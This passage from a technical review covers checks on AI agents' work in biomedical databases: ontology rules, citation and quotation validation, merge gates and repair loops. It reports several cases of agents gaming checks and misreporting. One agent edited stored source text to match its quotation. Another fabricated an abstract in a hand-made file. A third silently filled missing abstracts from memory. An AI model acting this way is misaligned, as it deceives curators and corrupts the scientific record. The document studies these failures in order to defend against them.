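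#### Where the false alarms came from

To find out which rules were at fault, Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the curated ontology's rules in stages:

| Rules in use | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Also domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Also disjointness | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Also a requirement that the ontology declare every term | 18.9% | 16.8% |

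About half of the flags from the class membership rules alone fell on wrong answers, making these rules by far the most reliable, but they caught very few errors. The domain and range rules added more false alarms than catches, both in number and as percentages of the correct and wrong answers respectively. The disjointness rules caught no errors that the other rules had missed, and the ontology declares only seven pairs of classes disjoint. The last requirement added the most catches, but also nearly as many false alarms as the domain and range rules.

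Two annotators then examined 32 false alarms from UniProt and three other public datasets. They agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of those, the query used a term that the ontology did not declare, like "population" in the Dublin example. In the other 11, the checker treated missing data as false.

Ontologies can also contradict their own data. UniProt's declares that one property takes decimal numbers, but all 139 of its values in the database are integers. It also limits five properties to a single value, although some entries have two. Neither annotator's agreed list includes a false alarm traced to such a contradiction, so undeclared terms seem to be the larger problem in practice. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, does not declare four properties that the data use at least 15,000 times each. On Rhea, the curated check flagged 63.0% of Sonnet's correct answers.

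Before using an ontology to check an agent's output, a project can run the ontology's rules over records it already trusts. Each violation indicates either an existing error in the records or a fault in the rules, and the project can correct it before an agent encounters it.

#### What the rules missed

The annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and agreed on the kind of error in 41. In 21, the agent had followed the wrong chain of relations through the database, and in 13 it had used the wrong filter or scope. They judged that almost none of the missed errors would have broken a structural rule, even in a perfect ontology.

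The language-model judge can catch such errors because its input includes the question. It flagged all 41 changes of meaning it was given, and on real answers it caught about twice as many errors as the curated ontology, with a similar false-alarm rate. But it missed most of the errors in real answers, it needs a model call for every answer, and acting on its flags made more correct answers wrong than it fixed wrong ones.

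Combining the curated and data-derived rules hardly helped, since together they flagged 19.5% of wrong answers and 17.8% of correct ones. Rules also caught fewer errors when the agent had already seen them, probably because an agent that has read the rules makes mistakes that comply with them. The share of wrong answers caught by the curated check was 14.3 percentage points lower when the agents' instructions contained the curated ontology than when they contained the data-derived one.

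The curated ontology did better on harder questions. Sonnet answered 11.8% of 170 human-written questions about UniProt correctly. The curated rules flagged 34.3% of its wrong answers and 11.7% of its correct ones, so their flags were right more often than random flags would have been. On 101 similar questions about Rhea, the rules flagged 41.8% of wrong answers and 41.7% of correct ones, which is no better than chance.

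### How queries differ from annotation records

These figures do not apply directly to agents that write annotations. An empty query result is a warning that needs no extra check, but an annotation returns no result, so a project has to look up the annotation's identifiers to get a comparable warning. Annotations can also include labels, and comparing identifiers with their labels catches many wrong identifiers that would break no rule about types.

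False alarms may be rarer for annotations than for queries. An agent writing a query can use any property in the database, including those the ontology doesn't declare, but an agent filling in a record has a fixed set of fields, so undeclared properties should not arise if the schema forbids unknown fields. Rules that are too narrow can still cause false alarms, as the climate statements and the bacterial annotations both show.

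The rules are likely to catch just as few of the most troublesome errors. A record that attaches one term to one phrase contains no chain of relations that could be wrong. Its typical error is a related term from the same branch. The closest equivalent in the query test is swapping a value for another of the same type, and the curated ontology caught 3.1% of those swaps.

The rules can check more when a record combines several terms. Ohlsen and colleagues, for example, found invalid SNOMED CT expressions in which a value did not belong with its attribute. Range rules can catch these errors, which no check of the separate identifiers and labels could have found.

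## Checking cited papers and quotations

Scientific databases usually record the evidence for a claim along with the claim, and an agent can invent a citation as easily as an ontology term. In DisMech, an item of evidence can hold a paper's identifier and a passage copied from the paper. The example below uses placeholder values from LinkML (2025), whose reference validator DisMech runs:

```
reference:
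  id:     PMID:12345678
  title:  TP53 in cell cycle control
supporting_text:  TP53 protein functions in cell cycle regulation
```

A PMID is the number PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gives each paper. Most journal articles also have a DOI, an identifier registered by the publisher. A program can check whether the identifier leads to a paper, then whether that paper has the stated title, and then whether the quoted passage appears in its text.

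### Resolving the identifier

To resolve a PMID, a program requests its record from PubMed. As with ontology terms, the request can fail even when the record exists. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked 4,863 citations from three agents that had answered open research questions with the help of biomedical databases. At first, the checking program counted a paper as missing when a database refused the lookup because of too many requests. This inflated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. After the correction, only about 35 identifiers (0.7%) did not exist. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which tested models' advice on orthodontics, reports that the same mistake would have raised its rate of missing citations from 74.2% to 89.8%.

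Jeong concludes that biomedical agents almost never invent identifiers, but the test is too weak to show this for PMIDs. PubMed assigns PMIDs roughly in sequence, so most numbers below the latest one belong to a real paper, and an invented PMID will usually resolve. Clinical trial numbers are much sparser, so invented ones are easier to detect. One of the three models, GLM-5.1, had a high rate of nonexistent identifiers (15.3%), most of them trial numbers.

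### Comparing the title and other details

One agent in Jeong's test wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited PMID 34407296. The agent named the right trial in its text, but that PMID belongs to an eye study that does not mention a vaccine. If the agent had been required to give a title with the PMID, a program could have found the mismatch, as a label check does for ontology terms. LinkML's validator rejects a record if the title does not match the paper, but it compares them only when the record contains a title, so a schema for agents should require one.

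The comparison of cited and real titles must allow for some differences. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", whose real title is longer and spells out "intellectual disabilities". An exact comparison would flag this reference as invented. A loose one would accept it, but would also accept an invented title that differs from a real one by a word or two.

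Some references have a real title but the wrong authors. In an audit of papers on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) set aside 225 references for closer inspection, typically for this reason. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compares the title, first author, year and journal with the record that the DOI leads to, and searches by title if the link does not work. It notes that a reference's DOI and its web link can lead to different papers. Comparing the year and journal can cause false alarms when a paper exists both as a preprint and as a journal article. In the test set used in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), 45% of the quantum-computing papers existed in both forms.

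*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested several checkers on 1,119 references, more than half of them wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that 2% of references are wrong, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions.

| Checker | Wrong references flagged | Correct references flagged | Share of flags on wrong references, if 2% are wrong |
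|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

A DOI lookup misses nearly four in five wrong references, since many have no DOI or carry the DOI of a real paper. Comparing the other details catches far more. But Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test and made most of the wrong references by altering real ones, so the results in the last two rows are probably too favourable.

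GPT-5.1 flagged nearly half of the correct references because it tended to label a paper as invented if even one database lacked it. Crossref (the registry where publishers deposit details of their papers), OpenAlex and arXiv each lack many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or its details conflict with a record. A person should look at the rest.

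When 2% of references are wrong, most flags from every checker are false alarms. An agent's unchecked output may contain many more wrong references. If one in five were wrong, about 80% of bibtex-updater's flags would be correct.

### How often references are invented

Models that can search the web still get references wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. All three could search the web. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory. When the models revised their answers against records that a program had fetched, 78.3% of the references were fully correct.

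These models had a real paper to look for, but models that choose their own sources can invent one. How often they do so varies widely. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reports that two reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no fabricated citations among its 40, but 34 only mentioned a guideline without details, so a program would have nothing to look up for those.

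Invented references also reach published papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found at least one invented reference in each of nearly 300 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025.

In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match because of formatting faults or gaps in the indexes, so the team counted only the excess over the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences. The team estimates that the four collections they studied gained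 146,932 invented references in 2025. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Topaz and colleagues checked the 97.1 million references in PubMed Central that carried a PMID, comparing the title in each reference with the title of the paper with that PMID. If the titles differed, they searched for the stated title in four databases and counted the reference as fabricated only if none had it. They found 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 60% of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Each fabricated reference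 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt it.

Both audits found that the problem is growing, but their rates are very different. In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PMID. An invented paper has no PMID, so it entered the audit only if someone had attached another paper's number to it. Topaz and colleagues also did not measure how many fabrications their method missed. Anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would raise the estimate by Zhao and colleagues.

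Authors had a chance to correct all of these references before publication, so the rates are a poor guide to how many such references an agent would write into a database without review.

### Invented papers in search indexes

A title search can return an entry for a paper that does not exist. Google Scholar has entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, which it marks "[CITATION]", so an invented work can get an entry once a published paper cites it. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes one such entry with 43 citations and points out that references to invented works existed before language models.

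Zhao and colleagues found a steep increase since 2024 in references that have a Google Scholar entry but no real publication behind it. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a supposed 2018 article, cited in a 2024 computer-security paper, that appears only in such entries, though it may be an internal document that outsiders cannot get. It also found the same invalid citation in 16 papers at major AI conferences. Google Scholar lists 220 citations of the cited work, which may exist in some form, because *GhostCite* also counts real papers cited with wrong details as invalid.

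An index can also credit an invented reference to a real author. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. Cabanac did not recognise the reference. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports that the cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

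Both large audits could have missed an invented paper if enough authors had copied the reference. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, and Topaz and colleagues did not count a reference as fabricated if Google Scholar listed it. A checker for agents' output should require a record from PubMed, Crossref or the publisher, and should not count an entry based only on other papers' reference lists as evidence that the paper exists.

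### Matching the quotation

For the last check, a program fetches the text of the cited paper, stores it in a file under the paper's identifier and searches the file for the quoted passage. With exact substring matching, the passage must appear as one unbroken run of characters. The program compares the passage with the text starting at each character in turn, until it finds a full match or reaches the end of the text.

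This test rejects invented quotations and all paraphrases, even accurate ones. It also rejects a real passage attached to the wrong paper, because each paper has its own file. It would probably have stopped the vaccine claim too, since the agent would have needed a supporting passage from the eye study.

The documentation is inconsistent about how strict DisMech's check is. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* describes exact matching with "no normalisation". According to LinkML, the validator first converts both texts to lower case, removes punctuation, collapses repeated spaces and spells out Greek letters. It also ignores anything in square brackets, which writers use for editorial notes. If a quotation contains "...", the validator searches for the parts separately and accepts them in any order.

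These rules matter more than they may seem to. Suppose the stored text reads: "There was no evidence that drug A reduced seizures. Drug B improved muscle weakness in 12 of 40 patients."

| Quotation in the record | Exact matching | LinkML's documented rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug B improved muscle weakness" | Accepts | Accepts |
| "drug B improved muscle weakness" | False alarm | Accepts |
| "Drug B helped patients with weak muscles" | Catches the paraphrase | Catches the paraphrase |
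| "Drug B ... reduced seizures" | Catches the error | Misses the error |
| "Drug B [never] improved muscle weakness" | Catches the error | Misses the error |
| "drug A reduced seizures" | Misses the error | Misses the error |

Exact matching rejects correct quotations because of a line break, a double space or "CO2" in place of "CO₂". Normalising the text prevents many of these false alarms, but removing punctuation can also remove a minus sign, so that "a correlation of -0.4" matches "a correlation of 0.4". A safer program would normalise only spaces and equivalent characters, and would accept a shortened quotation only if its parts appear in the source in the same order and close together.

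The last row of the table contains a word-for-word quotation that reverses the meaning of its source. Requiring quotations to be whole sentences would prevent this error but make the records longer.

Many false alarms come from missing text rather than from differences in characters. LinkML's validator always fetches the abstract from PubMed, but it can fetch the full text only if PubMed Central has it. For any other paper, a correct quotation from the results section will fail. Every quotation from a paper that the validator could not fetch will also fail, because the command for checking a single quotation returns only success or failure. An agent might respond by replacing good evidence from the results with a vaguer sentence from the abstract. The stored file has a field for the type of content, which a program could use to report "not in the abstract, full text unavailable" as a separate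 result and leave the quotation for a person to check.

DisMech also uses evidence from databases such as Orphanet, which covers rare diseases. It converts their entries into text files with a fixed layout, so an agent can quote a row of a table and the same check applies.

#### Real quotations that do not support the claim

An agent can copy a sentence accurately from a paper that has little to do with the claim, and the record will still pass every check in this section. In Jeong's test, GLM-5.1 judged from titles and abstracts that 15.9% of the real sources cited did not support the claim. GLM-5.1 was also one of the three models under test. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6%, and people without medical expertise who checked a sample also flagged fewer sources than GLM-5.1 did.

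The agents in that test did not have to supply quotations. A quotation check would have caught some of the unsuitable papers, and having to quote might have led the agents to read their sources more closely, so the rate could be lower for records with matching quotations. The DisMech team has not yet measured how often irrelevant quotations pass the check but plans to.

### Comparing stored text with the original source

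The quotation check is only as reliable as the stored source text it reads. DisMech reports a case in which an agent changed that text to match its quotation, so the check passed.

The team responded by allowing only the fetching program to create these files and by adding a test of their format. The test checks that the file name matches the identifier, the required fields are present and the file shows none of the known signs of fabrication. But a well-formed file with an invented abstract would still pass, because the test does not compare the text with PubMed's.

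Fetching the source again and comparing it with the stored copy can show whether the copy has been altered. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* proposes doing this for every file that has changed, or for a sample chosen to cover different kinds of source. The comparison should ignore differences in spacing and encoding, and it must run somewhere the agent cannot alter. Storing a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) in the same file would not be enough, because an agent that can rewrite the text can also recalculate the checksum.

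A stored file can differ from a fresh copy of the source without tampering, because publishers correct abstracts and databases revise their entries. The fresh copy may therefore no longer contain a passage that an agent or curator once quoted accurately. If the file's history shows that the fetching program wrote the old text, a curator can check whether the claim still holds under the new wording. If the source never contained the passage, the project should discard the quotation and recheck everything else that relies on that file.

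## Where the checks run: during lookup, at the end of the task and before merging

A project can control an agent's terms at three points. The agent can search the ontology before it writes a term and run the validator on its own draft, and an automatic gate can repeat the checks before the record enters the database. Searching prevents errors, while the validator and the gate catch errors the agent has already made. The gate is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on the agent to run it.

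### Searching before writing

Agents often reach databases through connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Every database has its own interface, and MCP gives models one way to use them all. With an ontology connector, an agent can send a phrase such as "poor muscle tone" and get back candidate terms with their identifiers.

Larsen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes*, measured how much this helps. Two clinical geneticists wrote four realistic patient notes with deliberate traps, such as symptoms that belonged to a relative. Five models then listed the HPO terms for each note at least 50 times from memory and at least 50 times with a search tool that returned the 15 best matches. In some outputs, a model had found a real symptom but given it a wrong or nonexistent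 identifier. The rate of these mapping errors fell from 40.9% to 7.8% with the search tool, and the share of listed terms that were correct rose from 56% to 90%. F1, which also counts missed symptoms, improved for every model:

| Model | F1 from memory | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.11 | 0.50 |
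| Average of all five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The study used only four notes, so its 2,000 or more runs show how much a model varies on the same note, not how well it would do on others. The scoring could also count a term as correct if it was directly above or below the right one in the hierarchy, so the 7.8% leaves out many terms that were merely too broad. Still, the drop is large and agrees with Born and colleagues' finding that nonexistent identifiers nearly disappeared when models had candidates to choose from.

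Searching did less for other kinds of error. The models must still have missed roughly 40% of the symptoms, given that 90% of the terms they listed were correct and their average F1 was 0.72. For symptoms they had to infer, such as from a measurement, F1 rose only from 0.20 to 0.34. Searching also did not significantly change how often they reported something that the note did not support. If a model infers a particular heart defect from a heart murmur, the search tool will supply a valid identifier for that defect.

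### Letting a program assign the identifier

A model can also write only names and let a program look up the identifiers. *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, from 2024, is an early example. Its program turns a schema into a template with blank fields and sends it to the model with the source text. Given "garlic powder (2 tablespoons)", the model enters "garlic powder" as the food and "2 tablespoons" as the amount. The program then searches a food ontology for "garlic powder", finds FOODON:03301844, and checks that the schema allows this prefix and this term in the field.

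SPIRES did almost perfectly on GO, but the test supplied the official labels, so the model only had to pass each name along unchanged. It did this for all 100 terms from an ontology of mouse anatomy. But on the disease ontology Mondo, SPIRES found the right identifier for 97 of 100 terms with GPT-3.5-turbo and for only 18 with the newer GPT-4-turbo. One likely reason is that the model rewrote some of the names, so the method replaces errors in identifiers with errors in names. For example, the model shortened "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage", which is a different concept.

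*DeepRoot* (2026), a system that extracts treatments from historical medical texts, divides the work in the same way. For each illness, a Gemini model writes a standard name but never a code, and a program checks the match against SNOMED. The model can also class an illness as ambiguous, or as a concept from traditional Chinese medicine with no equivalent. These options give it an alternative to inventing a match, which a model that must always answer with a term would not have.

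### What a validator adds after a lookup

In the test by Larsen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of mapping errors fell from 19.2% to 0.04% with search, so a validator would have found almost nothing to flag in its output. But if each model counted equally towards the 7.8% average, the other four must have averaged nearly 10%. A validator would catch the errors in which the identifier did not exist or did not match its label.

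It is also a safeguard for when the lookup fails. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 workshop at which 37 participants from the Gene Ontology Consortium used agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.6. In one exercise, the agent had to add abstracts to a table of papers. The organisers expected it to fetch them from PubMed and, for simplicity, had left out the validators they normally use. Many participants noticed that the abstracts were plausible but not the real ones.

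The session logs showed that the PubMed connector had sometimes failed to log in, perhaps because so many people were using it at once. The agent had then switched to another source, which returned truncated results, and filled the gaps from memory without telling anyone. A program that compared each abstract with PubMed's record would have exposed the substitution, provided it had its own working connection. Carbon and colleagues recommend using lookup tools and validators together.

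*Using Agentic AI to Review GO Standard Annotations* (2025) describes agents that look for mistakes in existing GO annotations. The agents can search GO, PubMed and a protein database as they work. For each annotation, they choose an action such as accepting it, removing it or proposing a better term. The system's stated limitations still include occasional hallucination. According to LinkML, the project also runs the term validator on the agents' reviews.

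### Running the validator during the task

If the agent runs the validator itself, it can correct errors before it submits the record. The Monarch Initiative's curation guide describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this for DisMech, validating the ontology terms and checking the evidence against PubMed abstracts during the session.

An agent can fail to follow an instruction to run the validator, particularly in a long session. When a session nears the limit of what the model can process, Claude Code deletes older tool output and summarises the conversation. This happened to 32 of the 37 workshop participants within four hours, and Carbon and colleagues warn that earlier instructions can get lost.

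A hook avoids this problem because the agent's software runs it automatically at a set moment, such as after every file edit. LinkML lists one project that runs the term validator from a hook whenever someone edits its schema. DisMech has a hook that validates proposed edits to disease records, according to the Monarch Initiative's *DisMech manuscript gap review*, an internal planning document. But this hook is in the settings for Claude Code, and DisMech also uses OpenAI's Codex, which follows separate instructions.

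### The gate before merging

DisMech keeps its records as text files in a shared repository. To change a record, an agent or curator opens a pull request, a set of proposed edits that others can inspect before merging them into the main copy. The repository then runs the required checks automatically, and any failure blocks the merge, even if the agent skipped the validator, misread its output or wrongly reported that everything had passed.

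LinkML lists several public projects that check their data before a merge or a release. One of them, a collection of gene sets, has checks for structure, terms and references, and a separate search for obsolete terms. If a database does not use pull requests, its maintainers can limit agents to a test copy. The workshop organisers did this for GO's pathway editor by issuing access codes that did not work on the production server.

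A check offers little protection if the agent can alter it. DisMech keeps its schema and checking scripts in the same repository as its records, and its agents edit the schema and other infrastructure under human direction. The team plans to test whether each agent can edit the schema or the stored source texts, skip a required check, or merge changes outside its task.

### How DisMech combines the checks

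DisMech has grown quickly. Mungall and Caufield (2026), in *DisMech*, put it at about 500 disorders in February 2026. By 29 July, the Monarch Initiative counted 1,635, with 79,862 items of evidence. Each pull request goes through these steps:

1. A program checks the structure of the record against the schema.
2. A second program checks the ontology terms and their labels.
3. A third program searches the stored source texts for the quotations.
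4. A language model reviews the changes against the guidelines for human contributors and suggests corrections.

The first three steps can block a merge. They run from quickest to slowest and stop at the first failure, so the validator does not fetch a paper for a record with a missing field. The model's review is only advisory. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* explains that a second model can detect problems of meaning that fixed rules miss, but is not an authority on whether an identifier or quotation is real. The query test by Orzechowski and colleagues supports this caution, since acting on their language-model judge's flags spoiled more answers than it repaired.

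A curator who disagrees with the reviewing model is supposed to record the reason. The team treats a recurring disagreement as a sign that a rule is unclear and needs rewriting. The manuscript says that nobody can silently dismiss the model's findings, but the Monarch Initiative's own review points out that this claim needs either an enforcement mechanism or softer wording.

Some changes can enter the database without a person reading them. A weekly scheduled job finds disease records with low completeness scores, assigns an agent to improve them and opens a pull request. The request can merge automatically if it passes the required checks, is not marked as a draft, and meets conditions on its author, its title and the repository branches involved. Those conditions establish where a change came from but do not test whether it is correct. Other pull requests follow different routes. The manuscript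 does not yet report what share of pull requests merge without human intervention.

The Monarch Initiative's review also has no results on how well the whole system works. It acknowledges that no controlled evaluation yet supports the main safety claim, and it describes two planned studies. In the first, the team will introduce one fault at a time, such as an invented identifier or a quotation from the wrong paper, into valid records. It will measure how often each check, the reviewing model and human experts catch the fault, and how often they flag unaltered records. It will also switch layers off in turn to find out what each one contributes.

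The second study will trace agents' changes through the repository's history, and experts will audit a sample of the merged claims. It should be more informative than the first, because Orzechowski and colleagues found that introduced faults were much easier to catch than agents' real mistakes.

### Fixed checks and human review

The usual safeguard for AI-written records is to have a curator approve each one. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* argues that curators cannot keep up with agents and in practice end up approving work they have not had time to verify.

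DisMech's numbers confirm the argument about volume. If a curator spent two minutes on each item of evidence, reading all 79,862 once would take about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The claim that reviewers stop checking carefully has less support, and the manuscript still has a placeholder where its reference should be. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, warns that human review can suffer from heavy workloads, badly placed approval steps and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It recommends testing human review directly, like any other control.

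In DisMech, people write the rules and programs apply them, which the team calls "human-regulating-the-loop". For example, when agents classed reports on animal patients as evidence from human patients, the team tightened the rules for classifying evidence, and the validation now flags the mistake. A rule like this applies to every later record.

Fixed checks cover much less than a careful reader does. They can confirm that a quotation exists, but an expert or another model has to decide whether it supports the claim. They also do not require all the evidence a reader would want. Only 47.1% of the causal links in DisMech have evidence of their own, and the gate accepts the other 9,500 or so with no quotation to check.

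Automatic checks may make human review less careful. The Monarch Initiative warns that passing the checks does not prove a record is scientifically correct. In one case, an agent created a source file by hand, with an invented abstract that contained its quotation. All the checks passed, and the DisMech team believes a casual reviewer would have approved the change. Fixed checks are better used to prepare records for human review than to replace it. They can catch invented identifiers and misquotations, which are tedious to find by eye, and leave reviewers more time to judge whether the evidence is relevant.

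The Cell Ontology, a vocabulary of cell types, leaves that judgement to its editors. According to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, language models draft definitions with links to the literature, and editors check each statement for accuracy and relevance. The editors also review longer descriptions from a resource called CellGuide, even though experts have already reviewed them. So far they have accepted 434 of 607 (71%), and the rest await further review. A term validator could catch few errors in these texts, because a sentence about a cell can be false without containing a wrong identifier.

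This level of review is feasible partly because the Cell Ontology grows slowly. It has 3,228 terms and has added just over 1,000 since 2019. DisMech added about as many disorders between February and July 2026, each with dozens of items of evidence.

Good presentation can also make reviewers' work easier. The Cell Ontology's editors see a plain-language summary of each proposed change, including how it affects the classification of other cell types. At the GO workshop, participants could watch the agent build its pathway diagram in their usual editor and correct it while the agent was still working.

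## How repair loops change error rates

When a record fails validation, a project can discard it, ask a curator to correct it, or return the errors to the agent and let it try again. The last option, a repair loop, costs far less than a curator's time. It usually lowers the number of errors that the validator reports, but the number of errors in the records may fall by much less.

### The loop as an algorithm

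```
record  ← agent writes a first version from the source
retries ← 0
repeat:
    errors ← validator checks the record
    if there are no errors:   accept the record and stop
    if retries = budget:      reject the record or send it
                              to a curator, and stop
    record  ← agent revises the record, given the errors
              and the source
    retries ← retries + 1
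```

With a limit of five retries, the agent writes at most six versions of the record. The validator has to recheck the whole record after each revision, because correcting one field can break another.

Systems differ most in what they do when retries run out. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) describes a system that turns papers about digital twins (computer models kept in step with a physical machine) into structured descriptions. In one loop, a language model scores each extracted passage from 1 to 5, and the system repeats the extraction for scores below 4. If the retries run out, it passes on the low-scoring passages with the rest. The other loop runs a reasoner over the finished description and, if the retries run out, returns a failure and no description. Only the reasoner loop is safe for a database, because it keeps out everything that failed the check. Fiter and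 colleagues advise against the scoring loop and recommend at least two rounds of the reasoner loop.

### An experiment with ontology definitions

In their tests of model-written definitions, Feng and colleagues also measured what a loop does to two kinds of error. Four of their five test sets held terms that the Disease Ontology or Uberon had recently added or defined. Each term went through these steps:

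1. The model receives the term's name and its parents, and writes a definition.
2. The model extracts formal statements from the definition, each pairing a relation with another term.
3. A program looks up every relation and term by name.
4. If a lookup fails, the model receives its old definition and the names that the program could not find, and writes a new definition. It gets up to five retries.

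A definition can read well and still fail. In one example, the model wrote "pterygoid bone" where the curated definition has "sphenoid bone".

The Entity Error Rate (EER) is the share of records that fail the lookup:

EER = (1/N) Σ e_i

Here N is the number of records, and e_i is 1 if record i fails and 0 if it passes. A record passes only if it has at least one statement and the program finds every relation and term in its statements.

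Records that pass go on to the reasoner. The Logical Inconsistency Rate (LIR) is the share of these that contradict the ontology:

LIR = (1/M) Σ c_i

M is the number of records that passed the lookup, and c_i is 1 if the reasoner finds the new term unsatisfiable.

Feng and colleagues tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, each as released and after training on existing entries from the ontology. The "stress set" contains 973 Uberon terms with strong constraints such as disjointness. The table gives the EER before and after the loop.

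| Test set (terms) | Qwen | Llama | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease Ontology 2024 (188) | 67.0% → 37.8% | 69.7% → 45.7% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| Disease Ontology 2025 (236) | 55.1% → 31.8% | 70.8% → 44.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.7% → 0.0% |
| Uberon 2024 (96) | 22.9% → 1.0% | 17.7% → 4.2% | 5.2% → 0.0% | 21.9% → 5.2% |
| Uberon 2025 (112) | 42.0% → 2.7% | 33.0% → 3.6% | 8.0% → 0.9% | 30.4% → 8.9% |
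| Uberon stress set (973) | 52.3% → 2.5% | 31.0% → 2.3% | 40.3% → 2.4% | 28.5% → 6.1% |

On Uberon, the loop removed most of the failures. On the Disease Ontology, the untrained models still failed on about a third to nearly half of the terms after five retries, while training alone brought the rate below 2%. This is probably partly because the error message includes the term that the program could not find but no alternative that exists, so a model that has not learned the ontology's vocabulary has to guess again. Adding the closest matches to the message might help, since Born and colleagues found that models almost stopped inventing identifiers when they had candidates to choose from.

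Contradictions were rarer and harder to repair. The reasoner found 63 across the twelve combinations of model and Uberon test set, and 24 remained after up to five more retries. Two combinations, both on the stress set, account for 34 of the 39 repairs. Trained Qwen went from 28 contradictions to 4, and untrained Llama went from 12 to 2. Trained Llama went only from 11 to 10 on the same set.

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback. A failed lookup points to one name, but a contradiction can arise from several statements together with rules elsewhere in the ontology. The model received only its current and earlier statements and a notice that its term was unsatisfiable. A reasoner that lists the statements behind each contradiction, as ELK can, would give the model more specific feedback.

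To limit retries, this second loop revises the formal statements but not the written definition. If the mistake came from the definition, a successful repair leaves a record whose definition contradicts its formal statements. The reasoner cannot detect this because it does not process the text.

### What a single retry achieves

If every retry repaired the same share p of the remaining failures, the error rate after n retries would be

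EER_n = EER_0 × (1 − p)^n, so p = 1 − (EER_n / EER_0)^(1/n).

Five retries reduced untrained Qwen's error rate from 67.0% to 37.8% on Disease Ontology 2024 and from 52.3% to 2.5% on the stress set. If each retry repairs a constant share p of the records still failing, p is about 11% for the diseases and 46% for the stress set. Each repaired record then takes 1/p retries on average, counting those spent on records that never pass, which is about nine for the diseases and two for the stress set.

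The assumption that every retry has the same chance of success is doubtful because some terms are easier than others. The easy ones pass early, so later retries go to harder ones. On Disease Ontology 2024, 126 records failed at first and the loop repaired 55. The final error rate would be the same if all 55 had passed on the first retry and the other 71 could never pass. In that case, the first retry would have repaired 44% of the failed records, and the 284 later retries would have repaired none. The error rates before and after the loop fit both this account and a constant success rate, but the two call for very different retry budgets.

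Fiter and colleagues define the conditional success rate as the share of runs that succeed at retry i among those that failed every earlier attempt. If this rate drops sharply after the second retry, allowing five retries achieves little more than allowing two.

#### Feedback or just another attempt

A retry with error messages gives the model both feedback and another chance to answer correctly. Feng and colleagues used random sampling for retries so that the model would not repeat itself, and some retries would have passed without any feedback. They had no comparison group that retried without the error messages, so their design cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of another attempt.

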